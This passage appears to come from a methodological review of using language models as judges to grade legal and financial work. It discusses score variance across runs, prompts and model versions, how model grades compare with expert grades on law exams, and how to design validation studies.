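A lawyer should confirm that each variant changes only what it is meant to change. If the added background mentions a real exception to the deadline, for example, the memo has improved and may deserve more points. The firm should also have every version graded several times, because a one-point difference between two single grades may be random. A judge that passes may still have biases that nobody tested for.

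### Repeated runs, reworded prompts and new versions

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the effect on grades by having 12 judges mark 977 Brazilian students' essays three times each at a temperature of 0.7. A judge's repeated scores for the same essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Setting the temperature to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of this variation, depending on the judge.

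More consistent grades aren't necessarily better, because a judge can repeat the same mistake on every run. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested, with a reliability of 0.992 across runs, but it also had the largest position bias.

Changing the wording of a prompt can shift scores too. Jinru Ding, Chao Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Knowledge to Agency*, tested this on CNFinBench, a Chinese benchmark with 29 kinds of financial task. They graded 20% of each dataset again with reworded prompts and compared the scores of six models. The scores changed by an average of 3.60 points, but the models stayed in almost the same order, with a median rank correlation of 0.96. Rewording is therefore a bigger problem for a pass mark than for a ranking, since a model that scored 72 might fall below a pass mark of 70.

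Switching judges had a larger effect on the ranking. When two CNFinBench judges ranked the same models, the median Kendall's tau was 0.74, meaning they agreed on the order of about 87% of model pairs.

Judges also differ in severity, which rank correlations don't show. In Sunkavalli's study, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than the human graders on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. Yet the two judges had nearly the same correlation with the human scores, 0.50 and 0.53. A judge's severity relative to other judges can also depend on the prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, the order of the judges from harshest to mildest hardly changed for the Portuguese essays (tau 0.89) but changed considerably for a second set of essays in English (0.56).

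A new version of a model can grade very differently from the old one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than its predecessor did. All five version changes in the study shifted the scores, the smallest by 19 points. A law firm that tracks the quality of its memos with such a judge could see scores fall sharply after an update even if the memos were as good as before. Keeping the same version helps while the provider still offers it, but one provider withdrew a judge during this study. Grading a fixed set of old answers after every update also helps, because it can reveal a shift. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect the four larger shifts, while the smallest required about 100.

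### Separating the sources of variation

Knowing how much each source contributes tells a firm whether to pay for more runs or for more judges. To find out, several judges have to grade the same answers several times. In this small example, two judges grade two memos twice each:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Memo A** | 9 and 7 | 5 and 7 |
| **Memo B** | 3 and 5 | 3 and 1 |

The average of all eight grades is 5. Variance is the average squared distance from a mean, and here it splits into three parts:

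- **Answers.** Memo A averages 7 and memo B averages 3. Each is 2 away from 5, so the variance is 2² = 4.
- **Judges.** Judge 1 averages 6 and judge 2 averages 4. Each is 1 away from 5, so the variance is 1.
- **Runs.** When a judge grades the same memo twice, each grade is 1 away from the average of the two, so the variance is 1.

A real study needs many more answers and judges. It also has to correct for the random variation that remains in the averages, and statistical software can do this.

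Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from the answers, which makes it a form of the intraclass correlation introduced earlier. One grade from one judge has a reliability of 4 / (4 + 1 + 1) = 0.67. If a firm averages the grades of several judges, the unwanted parts shrink:

reliability = answers / (answers + judges / number of judges + runs / total number of grades)

| Grades averaged | Calculation | Reliability |
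|---|---|---|
| One judge, one run | 4 / (4 + 1 + 1) | 0.67 |
| One judge, three runs | 4 / (4 + 1 + 1/3) | 0.75 |
| Three judges, one run each | 4 / (4 + 1/3 + 1/3) | 0.86 |

Running one judge three times costs about as much as running three similarly priced judges once each, but it helps less because repetition doesn't correct for that judge's severity. Even with unlimited runs, a single judge would reach only 0.80. Severity matters less if the firm only wants a ranking and the same judge grades every answer.

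Sunkavalli's essays show similar proportions. Differences between the essays and their topics accounted for 60.2% of the variance, the judges' severity for 16.7% and repeated runs for 7.8%. Nearly all the rest, 14.3%, came from judges disagreeing about particular essays, beyond their differences in severity. With these figures, one grade from one judge has a reliability of 0.60. Unlimited runs of that judge would raise it only to 0.65, while one run each of three judges would raise it to 0.82. The figures would be different for legal memos or financial plans. If the answers were closer in quality, reliability would be lower even if the judges graded in the same way.

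Nagl suggests a similar test for legal grading, with several runs, at least two judges and every version of the rubric. The test should count wrong passes and wrong fails separately, because reliability doesn't distinguish between them. A poor rubric can make every judge repeat the same error on every answer, which would make the grades look very consistent.

### Judge panels and shared errors

The reliability formula assumes that the judges' errors are independent. Under this assumption, if three judges each give the wrong verdict on 20% of criteria, a majority vote is wrong only when at least two of them err on the same criterion, which happens 10.4% of the time. With enough judges, the error rate would approach zero.

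Now suppose that each judge is still wrong on 20% of criteria, but on half of those all the judges make the same mistake. The majority of three is then wrong 13% of the time, and adding more judges cannot bring the rate below 10%. Judges trained before a limitation period changed, as in the earlier example, might all apply the old rule. Judges from different companies may also share errors, because they may have learned from similar texts or from each other's output.

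In the essay study, all 11 judges gave lower average scores than the trained human graders on four sets of English essays. Because the judges share this error, averaging their scores would give a very stable result that is still too low by about 19% of the scale. The two human graders of each set differed by about 1%.

Panels help with self-preference because the other judges can outvote one that favours its own answers. Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges from different model families. This reduced self-preference on the tests of simple instructions and maintained or improved accuracy, but some of the bias remained. The quality of the judges mattered more than the number of families they came from.

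Ding and colleagues go further and exclude a model from the panel that grades it. Their benchmark, CNFinBench, averages the scores of three judges, normally Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and either GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. When one of these judges is being graded, another model replaces it, so not every model faces the same panel. If the replacement is harsher, the model being graded can lose points only because it normally serves as a judge. A firm could avoid this by using only judges that aren't in the comparison.

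Disagreement within a panel is a useful warning. Pombal and colleagues found that criteria on which judges often disagreed were more prone to self-preference, so a person could check those verdicts first. Agreement is much weaker evidence that a verdict is right, because judges can choose the same one of two defensible readings, as most did in the Thai bar exam study. Nagl cites a 2026 study in which clarifying a rubric made model judges agree more with each other but not with people.

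## How closely model grades match expert grades

Models that give similar grades may be making the same errors, so researchers also compare their grades with experts' grades. But experts disagree with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match them.

### How much experts disagree

Klein and Hart (1968), in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, used a one-hour question that 16 US law schools had included in their Contracts finals. Each school supplied five answers, and 17 professors graded all 80 on a five-point scale. As mentioned earlier, the reliability was 0.58 for a single professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17. The professors did reward some of the same qualities. Linn, Klein and Hart (1970), in *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades*, found that essays on this question earned higher grades if they dealt with major issues and argued both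 sides.

German examiners differ as well. Nagl describes a mock exam for beginners in which 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 scripts. They had a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. On a scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass, the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average. This gap grows with the number of graders. If the grades for each script follow a bell curve, two graders picked at random would differ by about 2 points on average.

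These figures affect what counts as a good result for a model judge. Suppose an ideal judge gave each essay the average grade from a very large panel of professors. Its correlation with one professor's grades would be the square root of that professor's reliability, √0.58 = 0.76, because the professor's own quirks would account for the rest of the variation in those grades. The table applies the same reasoning to averages of several professors' grades, assuming their quirks are independent.

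| Expert grades used as the standard | Reliability | Correlation with one more professor | Correlation with an ideal judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One professor | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Average of 3 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Average of 17 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.98 |

An AI judge that reached 0.68 against the average of three professors would be doing exactly as well as a fourth professor, though it might appear to do better because the professors reach only 0.58 with each other. Nagl warns that many published comparisons have this flaw, because they compare the judge with the experts' mean or majority but compare the experts with each other.

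In BenGER, Nagl's own benchmark of German case solutions, three reviewers graded the answers independently, and a single reviewer's reliability was 0.63. Given that reliability, a fourth reviewer's grades would correlate with the three reviewers' average at about 0.73, and an ideal judge's at 0.91. The model judge's correlation was 0.76, so it did about as well as another reviewer would, which is a good result but well short of the best possible one.

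### Four US law exams

*Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that professors can use without technical work could grade law school finals. GPT-5 graded 205 exam scripts in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations from highly ranked US law schools, both with and without a detailed rubric. The researchers then compared its grades with the professor's.

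The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.93 across the four exams with the professor's rubric, and from 0.66 to 0.80 without it. Nagl adds that agreement was closest with the most detailed rubric, although four exams are too few to show that the detail was the reason. Having GPT-5 report a separate score for each part of the rubric didn't help.

A correlation of 0.93 is higher than the 0.76 an ideal judge would reach against one professor in the 1968 data. The modern professors may have graded more consistently. Unlike the ideal judge, GPT-5 also used the rubric of the professor whose grades were the standard, so it could copy that professor's priorities. Eric Posner, one of the researchers, says in the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* that the more structured the rubric, the more closely the model approximates a particular professor's approach.

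It is appropriate for a model to copy one professor's priorities when grading an exam. German law, for example, lets examiners set their own standards as long as they apply them equally to every student. Copying one professor is less useful in a benchmark, which is meant to test whether lawyers in general would approve of an answer.

The best benchmark for an AI grader is how closely professors agree with themselves when they regrade the same scripts. Cope and colleagues report this comparison for only one question. The professor's two sets of grades were closer to each other than to GPT-5's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. That result, from a single question, doesn't show that GPT-5 matched the professor's grades as closely as the professor's own regrading did.

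When the researchers reviewed the largest disagreements, they found mistakes by both the professor and the model. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, said it is impossible to know which of them graded better, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Dan Schwarcz* (2025). A correlation with the professor's grades can't show this either, because it counts every difference as the model's error.

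Correlation suits US law schools fairly well, since many of them grade on a curve and mainly need to rank students. It ignores how harshly each grader marks, so it is a poor guide to whether a model and an expert would pass the same students when the pass mark is fixed.

### German exams with and without a rubric

Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GradeLegal*, ran the study of 87 German exam papers mentioned earlier. They tested 27 models on two sets of student work, each about a single case:

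- **Public law.** The case concerned a city's ban on feeding pigeons. Sixteen students wrote for five hours under exam conditions, with only the text of the law to consult. The instructor who had set the exam graded their answers with his own solution and rubric.
- **Criminal law.** The case involved a car crash, a false confession to a speeding offence and a police search. Students had several months to write at home, and their 71 papers averaged about 6,600 words, more than four times the length of the public-law answers. Research assistants graded them with the instructor's sample solution.

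Each model graded every answer three times under four conditions. The first prompt had only minimal instructions. The other three added the instructor's guidance for graders, together with the rubric, the sample solution or both. The table shows quadratic weighted kappa with the expert grades for three of the models.

| Material given to the model | GPT-5: criminal | GPT-5: public | Gemini 2.5 Pro: criminal | Gemini 2.5 Pro: public | GPT-5.1: criminal | GPT-5.1: public |
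|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal instructions | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Guidance and sample solution | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Guidance and rubric | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Guidance and both | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

On average, the rubric improved agreement more than the sample solution did, even though the solution was more detailed. Al Zubaer and colleagues think this is because a rubric shows how many points each part of an answer is worth, which a model otherwise has to infer. But GPT-5.2's grades in criminal law agreed more closely with the experts' when it had the solution (0.47) than when it had the rubric (0.30), and GPT-5.1's agreement was lower with either document than with neither. Switching from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, with both documents and the same prompt, lowered agreement in public law from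 0.91 to 0.36.

Rubrics also help human graders agree with each other. In an earlier study of the same public-law exam, the spread between graders' marks was 5.25 points in a group without a point scheme and 2.94 points in a group with one.

GPT-5's result in public law, 0.911, equals the agreement between the instructor and assistants who used his rubric. That sounds as if GPT-5 could replace an assistant, but the size of its errors gives a less flattering picture. This is how its grades differed from the experts' when it had both the rubric and the solution:

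| GPT-5's grade | Criminal law | Public law |
|---|---|---|
| Too low by 2 points or more | 30.0% | 6.2% |
| Too low by 1 point | 12.7% | 4.2% |
| Same as the expert's | 12.2% | 29.2% |
| Too high by 1 point | 17.4% | 33.3% |
| Too high by 2 points or more | 27.7% | 27.1% |

In public law, a third of GPT-5's grades were at least 2 points away from the instructor's, and 60% were too high. Weighted kappa was still 0.911 because it compares the errors with those expected by chance, which are large when grades range from 1 to 15, as these students' did. If GPT-5's grades had a similar spread, pairing them with the instructor's at random would give an average squared difference of about 31. A kappa of 0.911 means the actual average was about 9% of that, or 2.8, so the typical error was about 1.7 points. An error of that size could easily decide whether a student near the pass mark of 4 passes.

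The figure of 0.911 is also the highest score among 108 combinations of model and prompt, and it comes from only 16 answers to one question, so some of that lead is probably luck. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 also exceeded 0.87, so strong models can grade this exam well, but the ranking among them is uncertain. The prompts also affect agreement. In the earlier study, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same 16 answers with a rubric and solution but different prompts, and its weighted kappa was 0.76 instead of 0.88. Al Zubaer and colleagues call the public-law result preliminary.

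The lower agreement in criminal law is harder to explain. The papers were longer and more varied, as the researchers point out, but the standard was also weaker. A legal expert wrote the rubric after the assistants had finished grading, so it may not have matched the weights they used. The study also didn't measure how closely human graders agree on these papers, so 0.60 could be an excellent result if two assistants would have reached only 0.65, or a poor one if they would have reached 0.90.

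Combining models' grades improved agreement with experts, though not in every condition. Al Zubaer and colleagues took the median grade from three large open models. With full information, this raised agreement from 0.79 for the best of the three to 0.88 in public law, but only from 0.45 to 0.47 in criminal law. For three smaller models, taking the lowest grade worked better than taking the median. It raised agreement from 0.34 to 0.49 in criminal law and from 0.79 to 0.83 in public law.

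Taking the lowest grade probably works because it offsets models that grade too generously, but it also makes some grades too low. In public law, the lowest grade from the three smaller models was at least 2 points too low for 37.5% of the answers. Someone who knows that a group of models is lenient could instead correct for the leniency directly, so that the harshest model doesn't decide every grade.

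### When the rules don't settle the grade

In the Thai bar exam study mentioned earlier, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), the experts disagreed about the standard itself. Three qualified examiners and 26 model judges each graded the same 15 answers, written by five candidates in response to three questions. Each examiner and model had the question, the official grading rules and a reference answer.

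The rules combine whether the final answer is correct with how good the reasoning is. A correct answer with unusable reasoning earns 0 or 1 point out of 10, and a correct answer with good reasoning earns 7 or 8. The rules don't cover a correct answer that leaves out the decisive section of the law. Three correct answers to a question about company directors relied on section 1023 of the Civil and Commercial Code but never named the decisive section, 1023/1, which makes an exception to protect people who deal with a company in good faith.

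| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Examiners' average | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.0 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

The examiners agreed that the final answers were correct. Examiner A considered the reasoning unusable without the decisive section, while B and C considered it good. The three judges in the table named the missing section in their explanations every time, but gave its omission less weight than A did.

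Across all 15 answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among these three judges. On the ten answers to the other two questions, alpha was 0.75 for both groups. The samples are small, and the 95% interval for the examiners' alpha of 0.36 runs from −0.09 to 0.71. But much of the examiners' disagreement came from the three disputed answers, and leaving those out raises their alpha to 0.73.

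Those alphas measure agreement within each group. To compare the groups, one can average each group's published scores. On the 12 undisputed answers, the three judges' average differed from the examiners' average by about 0.8 points out of 10. The largest gap was 2.5 points, on an answer that the judges scored 7.5 to 9 and the examiners scored 5 or 6.

On the disputed answers, the 22 judges that sided with the majority averaged between 5 and 8, in or near the range of examiners B and C. Three others averaged between 3 and 5, and the small model GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to A, with an average of 2.3. Large and small models from many companies tended towards the majority's reading, so choosing judges from different companies wouldn't have added A's view to the panel.

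How strong this pull looks depends partly on where the researchers set the cutoff. On the first answer, all three judges in the table called the reasoning "acceptable". That category falls between A's grade and the one B and C chose, but happens to be closer to B and C's.

On these answers, the examiners' averages are close to 5, a score that none of the three examiners gave, and the judges' scores are fairly near it. Comparing the judges only with the panel's average would therefore show good agreement on the answers where the experts disagreed most. Whether a candidate gets a 1 or a 7 depends on a rule that the bar council hasn't written. The council has to write it, because averaging scores or adding judges can't determine what the rule should be.

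### Agreement on individual criteria

A judge that works through a rubric makes many small decisions, so researchers can also check each decision. *Legal Research Bench* is a set of 413 US legal research questions. Three attorneys and three model judges each graded 45 AI-written answers to 15 of the questions, which produced verdicts on 341 criteria. The researchers used the attorneys' majority verdict as the standard.

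| Judge | Agreement with the majority | Kappa | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 0.72 | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 0.73 | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 0.71 | 3.2% | 10.3% |

Pairs of attorneys agreed with each other on 83.4% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.64. All three judges appear to do better, but they were compared with the attorneys' majority verdict. Nagl warns about this comparison because a majority verdict is steadier than one attorney's. When three people answer yes or no, they are either unanimous or split two to one, so 83.4% agreement between pairs means that the attorneys were unanimous on about 75% of the criteria. GPT-5.4 therefore agreed with the individual attorneys on between 79% and 88% of the criteria, depending on how many of its errors fell on split verdicts. That range is too wide to show whether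 it was slightly better or slightly worse than another attorney would have been.

The table gives error rates as shares of all the criteria, which makes wrong passes look rarer than they are. The attorneys marked only about a third of the criteria as failed, and GPT-5.4 passed 17% of those, compared with 9% for Gemini. The researchers chose GPT-5.4 because its two kinds of error nearly balance, so the overall score it gives a model should be about right. A law firm that wants to catch bad memos would have more reason to choose Gemini, even though Gemini also rejects more good work.

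GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys' majority on whether an answer passed in 86.7% of cases, even though it was wrong on about one criterion in eight and the answers had between seven and eight criteria each. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion, so many of the errors made no difference. For example, an answer that fails three criteria still fails if the model misses one of them. The attorneys agreed with each other on 87.9% of whole answers, but 45 answers are too few to distinguish the two figures.

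These questions were also likely to produce high agreement, because the attorneys who wrote the benchmark included only questions whose answers were objective enough for attorneys to agree on. They would probably have left out a question like the Thai one, where the experts read the standard differently.

LEXRUBRIC, the benchmark of Chinese legal questions, has a weaker check. Chen and colleagues had three legal experts grade six models' answers to 50 questions. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, ranked 90% of the pairs of models in the same order as the experts, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.80. Six models make only 15 pairs, so the judge and an expert typically disagreed about one or two of them. Nagl gives a kappa of 0.59 for the individual criteria, but it is hard to say whether that is good without a matching figure for the experts.

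Chen and colleagues also found that Qwen's ranking agreed almost perfectly with those of three other judges, with a tau of 0.97 to 0.99. The judges ranked 18 models with scores from 6% to 75%, and almost any judge could tell the weakest of these from the strongest. The comparison with experts covered only six models, which were harder to rank because they all scored between 56% and 75%. The high tau between judges therefore doesn't show that they agree with each other much more than they agree with experts.

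### Thinner evidence in finance

No finance study has had experts and a model grade the same large set of complete answers, as the law exam studies did. Most of the evidence for finance comes from checks that developers run while building a benchmark. PRBench's comparison with experts, described earlier, pools law and finance, and FrontierFinance's correlation of 0.63 is based on only 20 financial spreadsheets.

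*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement. It tests whether AI models can answer financial questions by looking up data such as company accounts and share prices. For each question, three models each produced a full record of their steps and final answer, and a model judge picked the best record. Four finance experts also picked the best record for 100 of the questions, and the judge's choices agreed with theirs at a kappa of 0.89.

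The kappa of 0.89 measures agreement on which of three records is best, not on grades. Picking the best record is easier than grading one. If two of the three contain failed searches or obvious mistakes, the judge and the experts will choose the third even if they disagree about how good it is. But the benchmark uses its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mainly to score each model from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including the accuracy of the final answer and how well the model used the data it found. A judge could pick the right record every time and still give an answer with a wrong debt figure 4 points out of 5.

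Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Fund2Persona*, come closer to personal financial advice, but their test of the advice relies on a model's judgments. They built AI advisers that imitate particular fund managers, using the funds' official filings. Their main test compared the holdings the advisers predicted with the funds' real holdings, so it needed no judge. To test the advice, they simulated conversations with 50 investors based on real customer data. GPT-5.4 Mini then compared each conversation with one from a generic adviser. It picked the adviser matched to the investor 51% of the time after three exchanges and 69% after five.

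Those percentages measure GPT-5.4 Mini's preferences. They would be evidence about the quality of the advice only if investors or financial planners tended to prefer the same conversations. GPT-5.4 Mini had also helped to write the advisers' instructions, so it may have favoured its own style. In another test, the researchers used a firmer standard, a fund manager's actual commentary, but still relied on a model to rank five imitations by how close they were to it. Their method came first for 30% of 40 funds, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

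No published study appears to have had financial planners and a model grade the same retirement plans. Until one does, a firm can't assume that the agreement found on law exams applies to financial plans. It also can't check whether a model differs from planners more than they differ from each other, because nobody has measured how much planners disagree on such plans.

### Which figures can be compared

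The legal studies differ in what the AI judge graded and whose grades its own were compared with. The figures below are all for AI judges that had a rubric, grading rules or a reference answer.

| Study | Answers graded | Standard | Judge's agreement | Experts' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cope and colleagues | 205 student scripts | One professor's grades per exam | Correlation 0.78–0.93 | One regraded question |
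| Al Zubaer and colleagues, public law | 16 student scripts | Instructor's grades | Weighted kappa 0.91 | Weighted kappa 0.91 |
| Al Zubaer and colleagues, criminal law | 71 student papers | Assistants' grades | Weighted kappa 0.60 | Not measured |
| BenGER | Solutions to 15 German cases | Average of three reviewers | Correlation 0.76 | Intraclass correlation 0.63 |
| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | 15 exam answers | Three examiners' separate grades | Correlation 0.52–0.76 | Alpha 0.36 |
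| *Legal Research Bench* | 45 AI answers | Majority of three attorneys | Kappa 0.71–0.73 | Kappa 0.64 |
| Chen and colleagues | 300 AI answers | Three experts | Kappa 0.59 | Not reported |

The highest figures come from student exams, partly because the quality of students' answers varies so much. Suppose two graders each make random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 4 points, the graders' correlation will be 16/(16 + 4) = 0.80. If the answers come from several good AI models and the standard deviation of their quality is only 2 points, the correlation falls to 4/(4 + 4) = 0.50, although the graders are as accurate as before. A judge that did well on a whole class of students may therefore be unreliable at choosing between two strong models. The important errors may also differ, as in the Polish procurement judgments,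 where good prose hid serious legal mistakes.

PLawBench, a Chinese benchmark in Nagl's review, offers one of the fairer comparisons because it compares both the AI judge's grades and individual experts' grades with the experts' average. The judge's correlations with that average ranged from 0.72 to 0.86, depending on the type of task, while the experts' ranged from 0.84 to 0.88. The experts' correlations may be somewhat inflated if the average includes each expert's own grade. Even so, the judge did clearly worse than the experts on at least one type of task.

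There are also fewer independent results than the number of publications suggests. The near-zero correlations for German criminal law and the weighted kappa of 0.60 come from the same 71 exam papers. The difference reflects newer models and the added rubric and solution, so the two results show how much the method matters, but only for one exam case. The public-law answers also come from an earlier study. The US, Thai and Chinese studies and *Legal Research Bench* each collected their own expert grades, so they are better evidence that the agreement isn't limited to one exam.

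The best results in the US and German exams also come from the same grader, GPT-5. If it tends to miss a certain kind of legal error, it could miss it in both countries. Another exam graded by GPT-5 would therefore be less informative than one graded by a different model. Both studies also used ordinary coursework and exams, in which few students would try to trick the grader.

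## Designing a validation study and correcting the scores

A firm has to test a model judge on the firm's own memos or retirement plans, because agreement figures from other people's exams can't show how well the judge will grade them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, check the grader for bias, and document each change made while refining it. The Network, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, also warns that automation can lead evaluators to focus on qualities that are easy for a machine to score.

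The document recommends validation but doesn't specify a sample size or an acceptable error rate. It also excludes tests of whether AI can do specialised work at a professional level, which covers much of legal and financial grading. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026.

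### Running the study

Suppose a law firm wants an AI judge to decide which memos are fit to send. It collects 100 recent memos, of which experts would fail 10, and the judge passes 2 of those 10. The judge's true rate of wrong passes could be from about 6% to 51%. If the judge instead passed 20 of 100 bad memos, the range would be 13% to 29%. The firm therefore needs to add bad memos, perhaps trainees' drafts or the output of weaker models. It also needs plenty of memos near the pass mark, where a small error can change the decision.

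An enriched sample doesn't show how often memos pass in practice. Its wider spread of quality also inflates the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' scores, as it does in student exams. The firm should record how many memos came from each source so it can weight each source back to its normal share when calculating overall figures.

At least three experts should then grade the memos alone, without seeing the judge's grades, each other's grades or the name of the model that wrote each memo. Nagl cites evidence that graders who have seen someone else's grade agree with it more often, so recording the grades in a shared spreadsheet would make the experts look more consistent than they are. If the experts later discuss a memo and agree on a grade, the firm should keep their original grades, because only those show how much the experts disagreed.

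The firm will probably adjust the judge's prompt until its grades look right. The firm can't then test the judge on the memos it used for this, because some of the adjustments will fit only those memos. RAND's comparison of grading methods found that automatic prompt optimisation often overfitted the synthetic data used to guide it. For the same reason, the firm needs new test cases once it changes the prompt to fix errors found in the test set.

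How the firm divides the cases also matters. Suppose it has 20 answers to each of 10 legal questions. If it puts 15 answers to the lease question in the tuning set and 5 in the test set, the prompt may already contain a hint about the 30-day deadline when the test begins. Nagl recommends splitting by task, so that all answers to a question go into the same set. Testing on four unseen questions then gives some evidence of how the model will grade answers to new questions, although 80 answers to four questions are much weaker evidence than 80 answers to 80 questions.

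A new judge model needs a new test, because an update alone can shift the scores, as it did in the essay study. For financial systems, Payzun and colleagues recommend treating a change of model or prompt as a controlled change and rerunning cases the system previously handled correctly, known failures and high-risk scenarios. For a judge of retirement plans, these could include a plan that earlier versions passed even though it ignored a market crash.

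### Comparing the judge and the experts fairly

Comparing a judge with a panel's majority, while comparing the experts with each other, inflates the judge's relative score. Suppose three lawyers and an AI judge each give the right verdict on 80% of memos and make their mistakes independently. Any two of the lawyers agree on 68% of memos, but their majority is right on 90%, and the judge agrees with that majority on 74%. The judge therefore appears six points better than the lawyers, even though it is equally accurate.

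Comparing each lawyer with the majority inflates the lawyer's agreement rate, because the majority includes that lawyer's own vote. Each lawyer would agree with the majority on 84% of memos, and the AI judge would appear ten points worse.

The alternative annotator test, or alt-test, avoids both distortions by leaving out one expert at a time and comparing that expert and the judge with the same remaining experts. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend at least three human graders and 50 to 100 answers. For numerical grades, they measure distance as the square root of the average squared difference. Suppose experts A, B and C give a memo 5, 7 and 8 points, and the judge gives it 7:

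| Expert left out | Remaining grades | Judge's distance | Left-out expert's distance | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 and 8 | 0.71 | 2.55 | Judge |
| B | 5 and 8 | 1.58 | 1.58 | Tie |
| C | 5 and 7 | 1.41 | 2.24 | Judge |

The test then proceeds in four steps:

1. For each left-out expert, calculate the share of answers on which the judge is at least as close as the expert, and the share on which the expert is at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
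2. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the expert's share minus a margin. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the human graders are experts.
3. Adjust for having run several tests, since each one adds a chance of a false success.
4. Accept the judge if it beats at least half of the experts, which means two out of three.

The margin lets a judge pass the test even when it does somewhat worse than the expert. If the judge is at least as close on 60% of memos and the expert on 75%, the judge trails by 15 points but will still pass with enough memos. Calderon and colleagues justify the margin by the high cost of expert grades, but say researchers should also consider how harmful mistakes would be. A firm whose judge checks filing deadlines has good reason to choose a smaller margin, though few of the 2024 models they examined passed with margins below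 0.05.

A judge can also pass without being able to tell good work from bad. In one set of ratings that Calderon and colleagues used, 89% of the majority grades were the top score of 5, so a judge that always answered 5 would have passed. A judge that approved every memo could also pass if nearly all the memos were good. The remedy from Calderon and colleagues is to give each grade equal total weight, so that the few bad memos count as much as the many good ones.

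In law, LEXam's judge passed the test, according to Nagl, though the three experts it was compared with differed considerably from each other. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a firm with only one expert have non-experts grade the same answers, then test whether the judge comes closer to the expert than the non-experts do. A small law firm could use trainees. The result would show whether the judge is a better substitute for the expert than a trainee is, but not whether it is as good as a second partner.

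The original test needs the same people to grade all the answers, which is impractical for a benchmark with a large pool of experts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its program repeatedly resamples the answers, draws three human grades for each, replaces one with the judge's and recalculates the panel's agreement. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If three experts have a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so the panel that includes the judge must have an alpha of at least 0.56, with a margin for random error.

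Omar and colleagues tried the test on 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, and 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of the combinations, or 47% when each used its best prompt. About 100 answers were often enough for the test. None of the datasets came from legal or financial practice, so the pass rates can't be used to predict results in those fields. They show, however, that a strong model can pass on one task and fail on another. The test becomes meaningless if the experts hardly agree. In simulations, a judge that graded at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

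### A perfect correlation that passes the wrong people

The alt-test gives a yes or no answer. Researchers also want to know what kinds of error the judge makes, and a correlation can't tell them. Suppose a judge gives every candidate in a German law exam, where 4 points is a pass, exactly three points too many:

| Candidate | Expert's grade | Judge's grade | Should pass? | Does the judge pass them? |
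|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 8 | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 12 | 15 | Yes | Yes |

The correlation is exactly 1, and even quadratic weighted kappa is 0.75, yet the judge passes everyone who should fail. Another judge might have a lower correlation but make no wrong pass/fail decisions if all its scoring errors are on candidates far above the pass mark.

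Subtracting three points would correct this judge's scores if the error is just as constant on other exams. The firm has to estimate the adjustment on one set of answers and test it on another. Nagl adds that adjusting the points-to-grades conversion to fit human scores changes the grading standard, so in an exam the examiner has to approve it.

A validation report should therefore include more than one measure of agreement:

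- **Wrong passes and wrong fails.** Wrong passes should be a share of the answers that deserved to fail, and wrong fails a share of those that deserved to pass.
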